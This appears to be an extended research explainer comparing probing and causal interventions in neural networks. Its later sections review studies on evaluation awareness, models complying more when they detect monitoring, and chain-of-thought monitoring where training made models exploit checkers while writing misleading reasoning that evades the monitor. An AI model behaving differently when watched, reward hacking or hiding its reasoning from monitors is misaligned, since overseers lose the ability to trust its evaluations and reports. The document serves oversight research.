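The probe gives the same result for all four networks. The mutual information between u and the answer misses the exclusive-or, as it did when the toy network compared shape and colour, even though reversing u always changes the answer. Measuring u and v together would find the missing bit. But a layer with 1,000 units has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, so researchers can't check every combination.

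Ablating one unit misses redundancy, because the other copy still determines the answer. Hu and colleagues describe a similar result in mice. When researchers briefly silenced the motor planning area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the planned movement. Patching u detects the redundant network, but it would fail if there were three copies, because reversing one of three equal values doesn't change the sign of their sum.

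### Early comparisons on language models

Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. For the results in the table, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and it got about 94% of them right before any directions were removed. The last column shows a control that removes the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
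|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

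The probe detected phrase boundaries far better than guessing, but removing the information about them did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions. For grammatical links, this comparison is not very informative, because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage.

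Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (about 0.09) between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction. They tested only six properties, which is too few to establish the result, though later studies often cite it. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of what a probe extracts. For example, the 93.5% accuracy for named entities is only about 7 points better than always choosing the most common label. If the properties are ranked by their gain over that baseline, the correlation with the drop in word accuracy becomes 0.77. This figure is also unreliable, because the method removed more directions for properties with more labels. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that decodable information can go unused.

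Even that result holds only for the inputs tested. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, BERT had to rely on context, and removing information about where phrases end from its representations lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 57.3%.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, researchers trained some models to judge entailment only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe recovered tense from one of these models with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy was only 61–64%, but it still differed by at most one point between the two kinds of training. In an artificial task, networks even encoded a letter that the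 researchers had inserted at random.

These experiments show that networks encode properties that training gives them no reason to use. The researchers did not change the representation of tense inside the models and check whether the output changed, so the experiments don't strictly show that the networks ignored those properties.

### Mismatches in both directions

Later studies have compared probes and interventions on the same activations. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count the shapes in an image. The model has tokens for image patches and a CLS token, which collects information about the whole image for the final answer.

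Researchers asked a model to count the objects in an image with two objects and in a copy with one object removed. They then copied the token for the object present in both images from one run to the other. In the middle layers, copying it from the two-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. The token therefore carried some information about the rest of the image, yet linear probes could not accurately recover the count from object tokens in these layers. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying the tokens no longer changed the answer.

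The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes recovered the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into the CLS token in the middle layers, which would override the patch.

The architecture partly explains why late object tokens have no effect. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier reads only the CLS token, so the other tokens can't affect the answer after the last attention layer. The evidence that the middle-layer tokens hold little decodable information is weaker. The probes were trained on about 750 images, with 768 activations per token and ten possible counts, so more data might have improved them. Patching also replaces everything in a token, so it doesn't prove that information about the count caused the change. With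 three objects, patching one token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, which suggests that these tokens carry a rough signal rather than an exact count.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets, a task with a known correct solution. Each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probe estimates of how many brackets were open had a correlation of 0.67 with the true number on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions these probes used had no effect on accuracy on those versions. But blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link cut it by 1.4 points.

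However, when Sharma and colleagues edited the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, they found that the decodable directions help the model locate the matching bracket. Researchers who only remove a feature from the residual stream may therefore miss a role that they could find by intervening elsewhere.

The mismatch between what can be decoded from a model and what affects its predictions also varies in size between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether directions that can be used to decode a concept's broader category also control which words a model predicts. Two Llama models scored relatively high on both decoding and intervention. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often reasonably easy to decode, but changing the directions had only a weak effect on the predictions.

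### The features behind a truth probe

A probe's direction can affect the output even if most of the features that seem to make up that direction do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively.

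The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features first by how closely each one's direction aligns with the probe, and then by a gradient-based estimate of how much a small change in the feature would shift the output between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. Two random rankings would share fewer than one feature in their top 100 on average, so these rankings are related, but only weakly.

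Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half: removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. With about 800 test statements, this gap is roughly 2.4 times its sampling error if we treat the two rates as independent.

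A further comparison used 16 features in each set, averaged over five random seeds:

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

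The paper's title is therefore broader than its result. Truth was decodable along the probe's direction, and removing that direction changed the answers more than removing any of the feature sets did. The failure came from choosing features by alignment alone, which ignores how strongly each feature is active. Selecting features by both alignment and activity flipped nearly three times as many answers. Selecting features by gradients alone did no better than alignment alone, perhaps because gradients predict the effect of a small change rather than complete removal.

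The intervention also did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, it flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features affect which answer the model gives, but the results don't show that they implement deception.

### Description length and erasure

Most of these studies measured probe accuracy, but *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* compares description length with an internal intervention. The researchers gave Chronos-Bolt, a time-series forecasting model, sine waves between 2 and 250 Hz. They used an online code to measure how well its activations revealed frequency bands, including whether a frequency was in the lower or upper half of the range. In all four blocks of the decoder, which produces the forecast, the code saved nearly all the bits.

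They then erased the distinction between low and high frequencies with LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible. They compared the main frequency of the generated wave with the frequency of the model's input. The typical error was 137.7 Hz before erasure and rose to at most 140.8 Hz, when they erased the distinction from the last three blocks and the output layer.

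Description length did not predict how erasure would affect the error. The four blocks had almost the same description lengths, but erasing the distinction from one block at a time, from first to last, changed the error by −0.2, +0.3, +0.9 and +2.2 Hz. Erasing it from the output layer alone, where frequency was harder to decode, reduced the error by 3.5 Hz. The researchers suggest that other parts of the model compensate when one loses the information.

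However, the test could not have shown a large effect. The unedited model generated accurate waves only up to about 25 Hz and failed completely above 130 Hz. The researchers calculate that always generating a frequency of zero would give an error of about 145 Hz, only 7.4 Hz more than the unedited model's. The strongest erasure caused about 40% of that possible increase. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* gives better evidence that equal description lengths can accompany different causal effects than it does that the model hardly uses frequency.

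*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) made a much larger comparison, using linear regression probes instead of codelengths. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers tested every combination of three models trained on EEGs, five clinical tasks and 63 standard features, such as the strength of particular brain rhythms. Of the 945 combinations, 89.6% met the criterion for encoding.

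For each encoded feature, the researchers erased the directions that varied with it at the layer where the probe worked best. They counted the feature as used if erasure reduced task performance by a statistically significant amount and by more than erasing random directions did. By this test, the models used the feature in 68.6% of all combinations and encoded it without confirmed use in 21.1%. Nearly a quarter of the encoded features therefore had no confirmed use in this setting.

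The count of used features may be too high. EEG features are often correlated, so erasing one also removes part of another. Unlike full LEACE, the erasure method also doesn't correct for how much each direction normally varies, so it tends to select highly variable directions. Removing those may do more damage than removing random directions, even if the feature is irrelevant. The count of unused features may also be too high, because some effects could be real but too small to detect.

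### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

A probe can sometimes recover the correct answer from a model's activations when the model itself gives a wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use a small counterexample to show that this doesn't imply the model had the information but lost it before the output.

Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final state R equal Z. The network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, then chooses the answer with the higher score. Answer 1 scores either −2 or −1, so the network always answers 0. Whenever it is wrong, a probe on R finds the correct label. But the label can also be recovered from the score for answer 1, which is −1 if Z is 1 and −2 if Z is 0. The information is lost only when the network picks the higher score.

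To measure a loss between the state and the scores S, we need to compare the remaining uncertainty about the label:

I(Z; R | S) = H(Z|S) − H(Z|R)

In the counterexample, both terms on the right are zero. Comparing a probe's accuracy with the model's accuracy doesn't estimate this quantity, because the model's chosen answer contains less information than its full set of scores.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this on checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model. Each prompt paired six names with tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about which task belonged to one of the names. They trained one decoder on the model's final state and another on its scores for 25 possible answers. They tested both decoders on a new prompt template.

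For the fully trained model's 193 wrong answers, the two decoders' losses differed by only 0.007, in favour of the scores. The 95% interval ran from 0.179 in favour of the scores to 0.162 in favour of the state. The test therefore found no evidence that the state held information missing from the scores. But the test was weak, because the decoders identified only 14% of the correct answers from the state and 18% from the scores, while choosing randomly among the six listed tasks would give 17%.

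Trained decoders can be misleading. At an early checkpoint, the decoder given the scores had a loss 1.8 lower than the one given the state. The scores cannot contain more information than the state, because the model computes them from it. The state must have been harder to learn from with only 20 training examples per answer.

### Incomplete and unselective edits

Intervention tools are also imperfect, so an edit meant to change one feature may leave part of it in place or change other features too. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call the first failure a lack of *completeness* and the second a lack of *selectivity*, and measure both with separately trained probes.

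Their test used BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT has to fill the mask with "lock" or "locks". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". Completeness measures how closely a probe's prediction of that number matches the intended result. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes a probe's prediction for the other noun, "keys". Both range from 0 to 1. The table gives scores in the last layer, with each method at its best setting.

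| Method | What it does to the feature | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Changes it to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Changes it to the opposite value, using gradients | 0.89 | 0.40 |

Amnesic probing removes features with INLP, so finding no effect this way is weaker evidence that a model doesn't use a feature. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes activations to the opposite side of their decision boundaries. At most settings, it reversed nearly all of BERT's choices between singular and plural verbs. More reliable edits generally had larger effects on the answers, which suggests that incomplete edits can hide a model's use of a feature. No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient-based methods worked best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep worked best in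 the last three.

Removal methods may score low on completeness partly because of a problem with the test. We can replace "boy" with "boys", but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. After removal, the activations may therefore be unlike any that BERT or the testing probes encountered in training. Canby and colleagues suggest that this explains the low scores.

The result of an erasure check also depends on which probe researchers use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed the directions that seemed to represent which language a text was in. In three of the four models, the original classifier's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36%. But a linear classifier trained on the edited activations could still identify the language, so the feature had not been erased.

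A large effect doesn't prove that an intervention changed the intended feature. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looked for features that respond to grammatical errors and ablated them. This made ungrammatical sentences more probable, as predicted, but it often changed the probability of grammatical sentences about as much. The features influenced the probability of sentences in general, not specifically those with errors.

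### Unnatural activations and replacement values

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the original value. In the redundant network, replacing u with 0 or −1 never changes the answer. Replacing it with +1 changes the answer on half the inputs, because the sum can then never fall below zero. A researcher who tried only one of these values could conclude that u matters or that it doesn't, depending on which one they chose. Hu and colleagues note that the results of activation patching also vary with how researchers corrupt the input and how they score the output.

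Patching sets a unit only to values it takes on normal inputs, but it can still create combinations of values that never occur. In the redundant network, u and v are always equal until the patch makes them differ. The network's answer then depends on the rule that a sum of zero gives +1, which has no effect on normal inputs.

A sudden intervention can also exaggerate a component's role. In an example from Hu and colleagues, zebra finches immediately sing worse when researchers temporarily silence one brain region, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The temporary silencing also disrupts other circuits, so its immediate effect doesn't isolate what the region does.

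Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, can produce behaviour that the model would not produce by itself. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B on prompts that it had got wrong. At training step 8,000, steering towards the correct answer fixed 239 of 298 errors, steering towards the probe's answer fixed 56, and adding a random direction of the same size fixed 12. By the end of training, the figures were 241, 174 and 21 out of 271 errors. Activations at the steered layer could therefore control the answer early in training, but Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that successful steering doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

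### Measuring bits under intervention

We can also combine the two approaches by setting one variable at random and measuring how many bits another variable then carries about the setting. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006), Ay and Polani call this quantity *information flow*. They compare it to putting dye in a river. If the dye appears at another place, water must have flowed there, whereas two places may contain similar water because they share a source.

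Let X be the variable that we set, Y the outcome and S any other variables that we hold fixed. Writing do(x) for setting X to x, the flow for one choice of s is

Σ p(x | do(s)) p(y | do(x), do(s)) log₂ [p(y | do(x), do(s)) / p̄(y | do(s))]

where the sum runs over all values of x and y, and p̄ is the average distribution of y over the random settings of x. Averaging over s gives the information flow from X to Y while imposing S. The formula is that of ordinary mutual information, except that its probabilities describe what happens when we set the variables instead of merely observing them.

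The table below applies this to the four networks. In the redundant network, u and v are copies of the same earlier bit, so setting one doesn't change the other.

| Network | Information between u and the answer | The same, given v | Flow from u, v left alone | Flow from u, imposing v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
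| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the exclusive-or network, we have to hold v fixed to see the effect of intervening on u. If v still varies at random, setting u to either value leaves both answers equally likely, so the flow is zero. In the redundant network, observation gives either 1 bit or none, depending on whether we already know v, and neither figure measures how much u controls the answer. When v is set to +1, the answer is +1 whatever u is, and when v is set to −1, u determines the answer completely, so the flow averages 0.5 bits over the two cases.

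Information flow can also distinguish mechanisms that look the same in ordinary data. In an example from Ay and Polani, X and Y are copies of the same random bit. In one system, the output Z always copies X. In the other, Z copies X when X and Y agree but is random when they differ. Since X and Y never differ without intervention, observation can't distinguish the systems. If we set Y by intervention, however, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first system and 0.31 bits in the second.

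The two systems differ only in states that never arise without intervention, so information flow has the same weakness as patching. The systems are equivalent for someone who wants to predict how a model behaves on familiar inputs. The difference matters if X and Y might vary separately on new inputs.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out that information flow, unlike mutual information, need not obey the chain rule, by which the information from two sources together equals the information from one plus what the other adds. We therefore can't generally divide a model's total reliance among its components by adding up their flows. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) notes that information flow is also hard to state as the answer to a concise causal question, unlike an ordinary effect such as the change in the probability of an answer.

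The flow from a feature with two values is simple to calculate if we can change the feature while holding the rest of the prompt fixed. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.4 without the feature and 0.6 with it. If we include the feature half the time, the average probability is 0.5, and the flow is H(0.5) − H(0.4) = 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the flow is 0.53 bits. Researchers should report the change in probability alongside the flow, because a change of 20 percentage points can matter a lot in practice even when the flow is only 0.03 bits.

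They should also calculate the flow separately for each prompt before averaging. If a feature raises the probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.9 on half the prompts and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 on the rest, the average probability is 0.5 with or without the feature. The flow calculated from those averages is zero, although the feature carries 0.53 bits on every prompt. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the prompt in the role of v.

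Observation and intervention can give the same number of bits when the data come from a randomised experiment. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) proves this for a system that generates images from independent random factors and passes them to a classifier. Nothing else influences both a factor and the classifier's output, so the information flow, which is defined by intervention, equals ordinary conditional mutual information. In natural text, features tend to occur together, so the two measures are not guaranteed to match.

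Even without that guarantee, observational bit counts can help researchers decide where to intervene. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) used a different measure of information flow, which also requires no intervention, to choose which parts of a trained network to edit. Editing those parts could reduce an unwanted influence on the output while preserving a desired one. Choosing targets this way can save many experiments when there are thousands of candidates. But screening units one at a time would discard both units of the exclusive-or network, so researchers also need to test some groups of units that individually score zero.

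## Could bit counts reveal that a model relies on signs of oversight?

Developers test language models before release, assuming they will behave the same way afterwards. If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, the results are misleading, and the best scores may go to models that are good at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance can grow during reinforcement learning.

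An oversight cue is part of the input, such as a statement that a grader will read the reply or a layout typical of exams. The model may also have an internal estimate, in its activations, of how likely it is that it is being watched. A cue can change behaviour without changing that estimate. For example, the word "hypothetically" may make a request seem less serious whether or not anyone is watching. The estimate can also be high when researchers have added no cue. Researchers directly control only the cue, so it is easiest to start by measuring how the cue affects behaviour.

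### Assigning the cue at random

Suppose evaluators take a set of tasks, toss a coin to decide whether to add a cue to each one, and leave everything else unchanged. With C for the cue, A for the model's action and T for the task, they can then measure

I(C; A | T) = H(A | T) − H(A | C, T)

A coin toss decides the cue, so this mutual information equals the information flow from cue to action and therefore measures a causal effect. Estimating it requires no access to the model's activations.

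Suppose the model follows its rules 95% of the time with the cue and 80% of the time without it, and half the trials include the cue. Overall it complies 87.5% of the time, so the information is

H(0.875) − ½ [H(0.95) + H(0.80)] = 0.544 − 0.504 = 0.04 bits

Violations rise from 5% to 20% when the cue is absent, even though the cue carries only 0.04 bits about the action, compared with 1 bit for a cue that fully determined it. An evaluator whose tests always contained the cue would underestimate the violation rate without it by a factor of four.

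The same number of bits can describe very different changes. Compliance rates of 62% and 38% also give 0.04 bits, although violations rise only 1.6-fold. If violations rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the cue carries only 0.003 bits. The measure has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the cue makes the model comply more or less. It also depends on how often evaluators include the cue. If they include it in one trial in ten instead of half, the model in the first example gives 0.013 bits.

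### Rare and severe cases

The average is far smaller if the model responds to the cue only on certain tasks. If the gap between 95% and 80% appears on one task in a thousand, the average is about 0.00004 bits. Even if the model always complied when the cue was present on those tasks and never when it was absent, the average would be only 0.001 bits. Excess description length is insensitive to rare inputs for the same reason.

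A small average bit count therefore does not establish that a model is safe. Suppose a violation does one unit of harm on an ordinary task and 10,000 on the rare task. A 15-point gap on the rare task alone adds an average of 1.5 units of harm per task when the cue is absent. The same gap on every ordinary task would add only 0.15 units, although it would account for a thousand times as many bits.

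Evaluators should therefore report violation rates with and without the cue for each type of task, and list the most severe types separately. They should also choose severe tasks deliberately. About 150 trials on the affected task would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, but drawing tasks at random from the whole set would take about 150,000 trials to include that many.

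A model may rely on signs of oversight even if the cue measures zero bits on every task, because both versions of a task may look like a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule only when it estimates the chance of being tested at below 50%. If its estimate is 90% with the cue and 85% without it, it follows the rule in both versions, and the cue has no effect on its behaviour. In real use the estimate might be 20%, and the model would break the rule. Randomly assigning the cue measures its effect on the chosen tasks, but doesn't make the version without the cue resemble real use.

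### The effect of cues on open models

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 openly available models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For one experiment, they gave 35 of these models harmful requests framed in different ways, and another language model judged whether each answer complied.

| Framing | Average compliance with harmful requests |
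|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |

These averages give about 0.003 bits when we compare the original request with the version that mentions a grader. Comparing the real-situation and grader versions is more relevant to oversight, and gives only about 0.0002 bits, so on average both framings made the models more cautious by about the same amount.

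These figures are lower bounds on the information per model and request, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the averages. One of these framings lowered compliance by 44.3 percentage points in one model, and a "hypothetical" framing raised it by 30.1 points in Qwen2-7B.

Bit counts also depend on how researchers score the model's actions. Nayan and colleagues found a significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons when a language model judged the actions, but in only one when they searched for keywords. A crude score discards information about what the tested model did, so the bit count may be low even if the model relies on signs of oversight.

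### Probing and steering the internal estimate

To look for a model's internal estimate of whether it is being tested, researchers usually average its activations separately on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. They subtract one average from the other to get a direction in activation space, then check how well new prompts separate along it. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random test prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, with 0.5 being chance.

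Across 35 models, Nayan and colleagues found that each model's best layer had a probe score between 0.60 and 0.86. The highest came from layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but that model's layers averaged only 0.56. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the results inflates the score. Probe scores were almost unrelated to how well the models could tell test transcripts from real ones when asked (rank correlation −0.11).

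They then used these directions to steer the models. In three models, steering one layer changed the AUROC of the model's own judgements about transcripts by at most 0.017. In a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering layers 4, 9 and 15 together lowered the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.552, while steering the same layers along a random direction gave 0.685. Steering also changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points.

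This is evidence that the direction can influence behaviour, but it has weaknesses. The single-layer and multi-layer tests used different models, so the number of layers may not explain the difference in results. When the researchers steered the other way, the random direction also lowered the AUROC almost as much as the learned one did, to 0.608 compared with 0.601.

Surprisingly, steering towards "evaluation" also made the model comply with harmful requests more often, and steering towards "deployment" made it comply less often. Yet across the 35 models, telling a model that a grader would assess its response lowered average compliance. If the steering direction represented an estimate of being tested, and models behaved better when that estimate was high, we would expect steering towards "evaluation" to lower compliance too. The direction may instead represent some other difference between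 the two sets of prompts.

Heidari and colleagues separately examined what six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters represent, what they write and what steering can change. They built their directions from 16 pairs of prompts, such as one that introduced a real user and one that introduced an AI evaluator. In every model, the direction from at least one layer distinguished new benchmark prompts from new prompts taken from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7. But the models rarely wrote that they were being tested. A language model scored their responses for this on a scale from 0 to 3, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses to benchmark prompts scored 0.

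They also measured the mutual information between the probe's score for a prompt and the judge's score for the response. It stayed below 0.04 nats (0.06 bits) at every layer of every model, and its peak was within about 0.006 nats of the peak for random directions. The probe's scores therefore gave almost no information about which responses would mention a test.

In Nemotron3-49B, however, the bit count was bound to be small, because 99.83% of the responses scored 0. The judge's scores therefore have an entropy of only 0.02 bits, and no probe could carry more information about them than that. All the prompts in this comparison also came from a benchmark, so it shows only whether the probe predicts differences among test prompts. Finding out whether a model mentions tests more often during tests than in real use would also require prompts from real use.

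Steering had a clearer effect. Heidari and colleagues steered four models by pushing their activations towards "evaluation". This raised the average judge score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and some settings produced empty responses. Steering along a direction can therefore change what a model writes about tests even when the direction doesn't predict what the unsteered model will write. But the experiment measured only statements about being tested, not whether the model would obey its rules less when it believed nobody was watching.

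### Confounding by prompt style

Test prompts differ from ordinary ones in many ways besides their purpose. Benchmarks contain numbered options and self-contained problems, while real users write casually and leave things out. A probe may detect these differences rather than any estimate by the model that it is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varies format and context separately, so that some ordinary requests look like benchmark questions and some tests look like casual messages. Probes trained in the standard way mostly tracked the format.

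The models' own judgements had a similar problem. On Devbunova's prompts, Nayan and colleagues found that the AUROC of Gemma2-9B-Instruct's judgements fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. Probes did somewhat better, with best-layer scores of 0.63 to 0.75 across ten Gemma models. Nayan and colleagues also note that Devbunova recovered a genuine context signal by using a training set in which format and context are unrelated. So format explains much, but perhaps not all, of the usual evidence.

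The direction also depends on the wording of the prompts used to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the same task text in each of the 36 combinations. Two directions built from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Directions from different combinations had an average similarity of 0.37.

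The choice of wording for ordinary use can reverse a study's conclusion. Among four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size was +0.94 with one such wording and −0.82 with another, although the wording that announced the test was the same. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. That share might be higher for models from more than one family, but the correlation also changed sign in two other families. Noël calculates that using more wordings would make comparisons between models more reliable, but testing more items with one wording would hardly help.

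### What description length and bottlenecks could add

No published study appears to have applied description-length probing or an information bottleneck to oversight cues. Noël cites the work on description length and observes that researchers have not yet applied such standards to these probes. The two methods could help with some of the problems above, but neither would remove the need to change the cue.

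A codelength could show how much of a probe's success format can't explain. Suppose half the prompts in a set are tests, and a simple format feature matches the correct label 90% of the time. The format alone saves 0.53 bits per label and gives an AUROC of 0.9, higher than the best-layer score of any of the 35 models that Nayan and colleagues compared. A probe that saves 0.5 bits per label may therefore have learned only the format, while one that saves 0.6 bits must also use other information that saves at least 0.07 bits. Researchers could measure this remainder by giving the format to both Alice and Bob and counting the extra bits the activations save.

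Researchers could also encode the model's actions instead of the test labels. Suppose Bob already knows the task and the cue. If the model's position along the "evaluation" direction still helps him predict whether it broke a rule, the supposed internal estimate varies with behaviour even when the cue stays the same. This finding would be more relevant than another accurate classifier of prompts, but it would still be a correlation. Researchers would have to change the activations to test whether the direction affects behaviour.

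An information bottleneck could help locate a cue. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), the closest existing work, uses integrated gradients to score the words that lead a model to answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment" when asked which a text is. A small Phi-3 model relied on isolated details of the text, while a larger one used longer passages. A bottleneck could produce similar scores in bits. But to study reliance on oversight, it would have to preserve what the model does on the task, since a model may correctly recognise a test when asked but ignore that fact while doing the task.

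If the cue is a separate sentence, deleting it at random is simpler than using a bottleneck and gives better evidence. A bottleneck would be more useful for a cue that runs through the whole prompt, such as its style. It also works on one prompt at a time, so it could reveal a rare case that an average over thousands of ordinary tasks would hide, provided someone chose the right prompt to examine.

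Redundancy would be a serious problem, because tests often contain several cues. If either the layout or a sentence about grading is enough for the model to detect a test, the bottleneck can keep one and assign zero bits to the other. A model that detected the bottleneck's noise might also treat it as a sign of testing. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Fornasiere and colleagues which reports that language models detect Gaussian noise applied to their activations.

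### Information in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. People or other models can read it for signs of misbehaviour, but only if it is connected to what the model then does. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measure this connection by

I(O; Z | X)

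where X is the prompt, Z the written reasoning and O the output. This is the average number of bits that the reasoning carries about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals.

A monitor is usually meant to detect one property of the output, Y, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can improve the accuracy of an ideal monitor by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)), with the information in nats. This limit can be large even when the information is small, since 0.01 nats allows an improvement of up to 14 percentage points.

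They also show that the information about the whole output splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The information that the reasoning carries about the output is the sum of two parts, one about the property of interest and one about everything else. If the total is zero, the reasoning can't help the monitor, but a positive total doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose the output is a program that is either long or short and either honest or cheating, with all four combinations equally likely. If the reasoning reveals only the length, it carries 1 bit about the output but none about whether the program cheats.

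To estimate the information during training, Anwar and colleagues sample 16 pieces of reasoning and their outputs for each prompt. They compare how probable an output is given its own reasoning with its average probability over all 16:

log₂ p(o | x, z) − log₂ [average of p(o | x, zₖ) over the group]

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15 chains of reasoning, the estimate is about 2.5 bits. It cannot exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits, because the average includes the output's own reasoning. The estimate is divided by the output's length and used as an extra reward.

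They tested this reward in three settings that allowed cheating. In one, a program earned the reward by passing two visible tests, whether or not it solved the problem in general. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics question. In the third, the model had to translate theorems into the formal language Lean, and the checker tested only whether the result compiled.

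In the mathematics and Lean settings, training for the task alone made the reasoning misleading. The models wrote what looked like genuine solutions, then gave outputs that exploited the checker. An extra reward for avoiding a monitor's suspicion made the reasoning more misleading in all three settings, and the mutual information fell further. When the researchers also rewarded mutual information, the coding model stopped cheating, the mathematics model never started, and the Lean model cheated less. The monitor's accuracy stayed high in the coding and mathematics settings but was less stable in Lean.

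The bit count was a better guide to the monitor's accuracy before it became a training target. With the reward for avoiding suspicion, the rank correlation between the two during training was 0.93 for coding and 0.87 for mathematics. With the mutual information reward added, it fell to 0.35 and 0.04, perhaps partly because both quantities then stayed high and varied less. In the Lean setting, the correlation was weak under the other rewards and negative (−0.42) under the mutual information reward.

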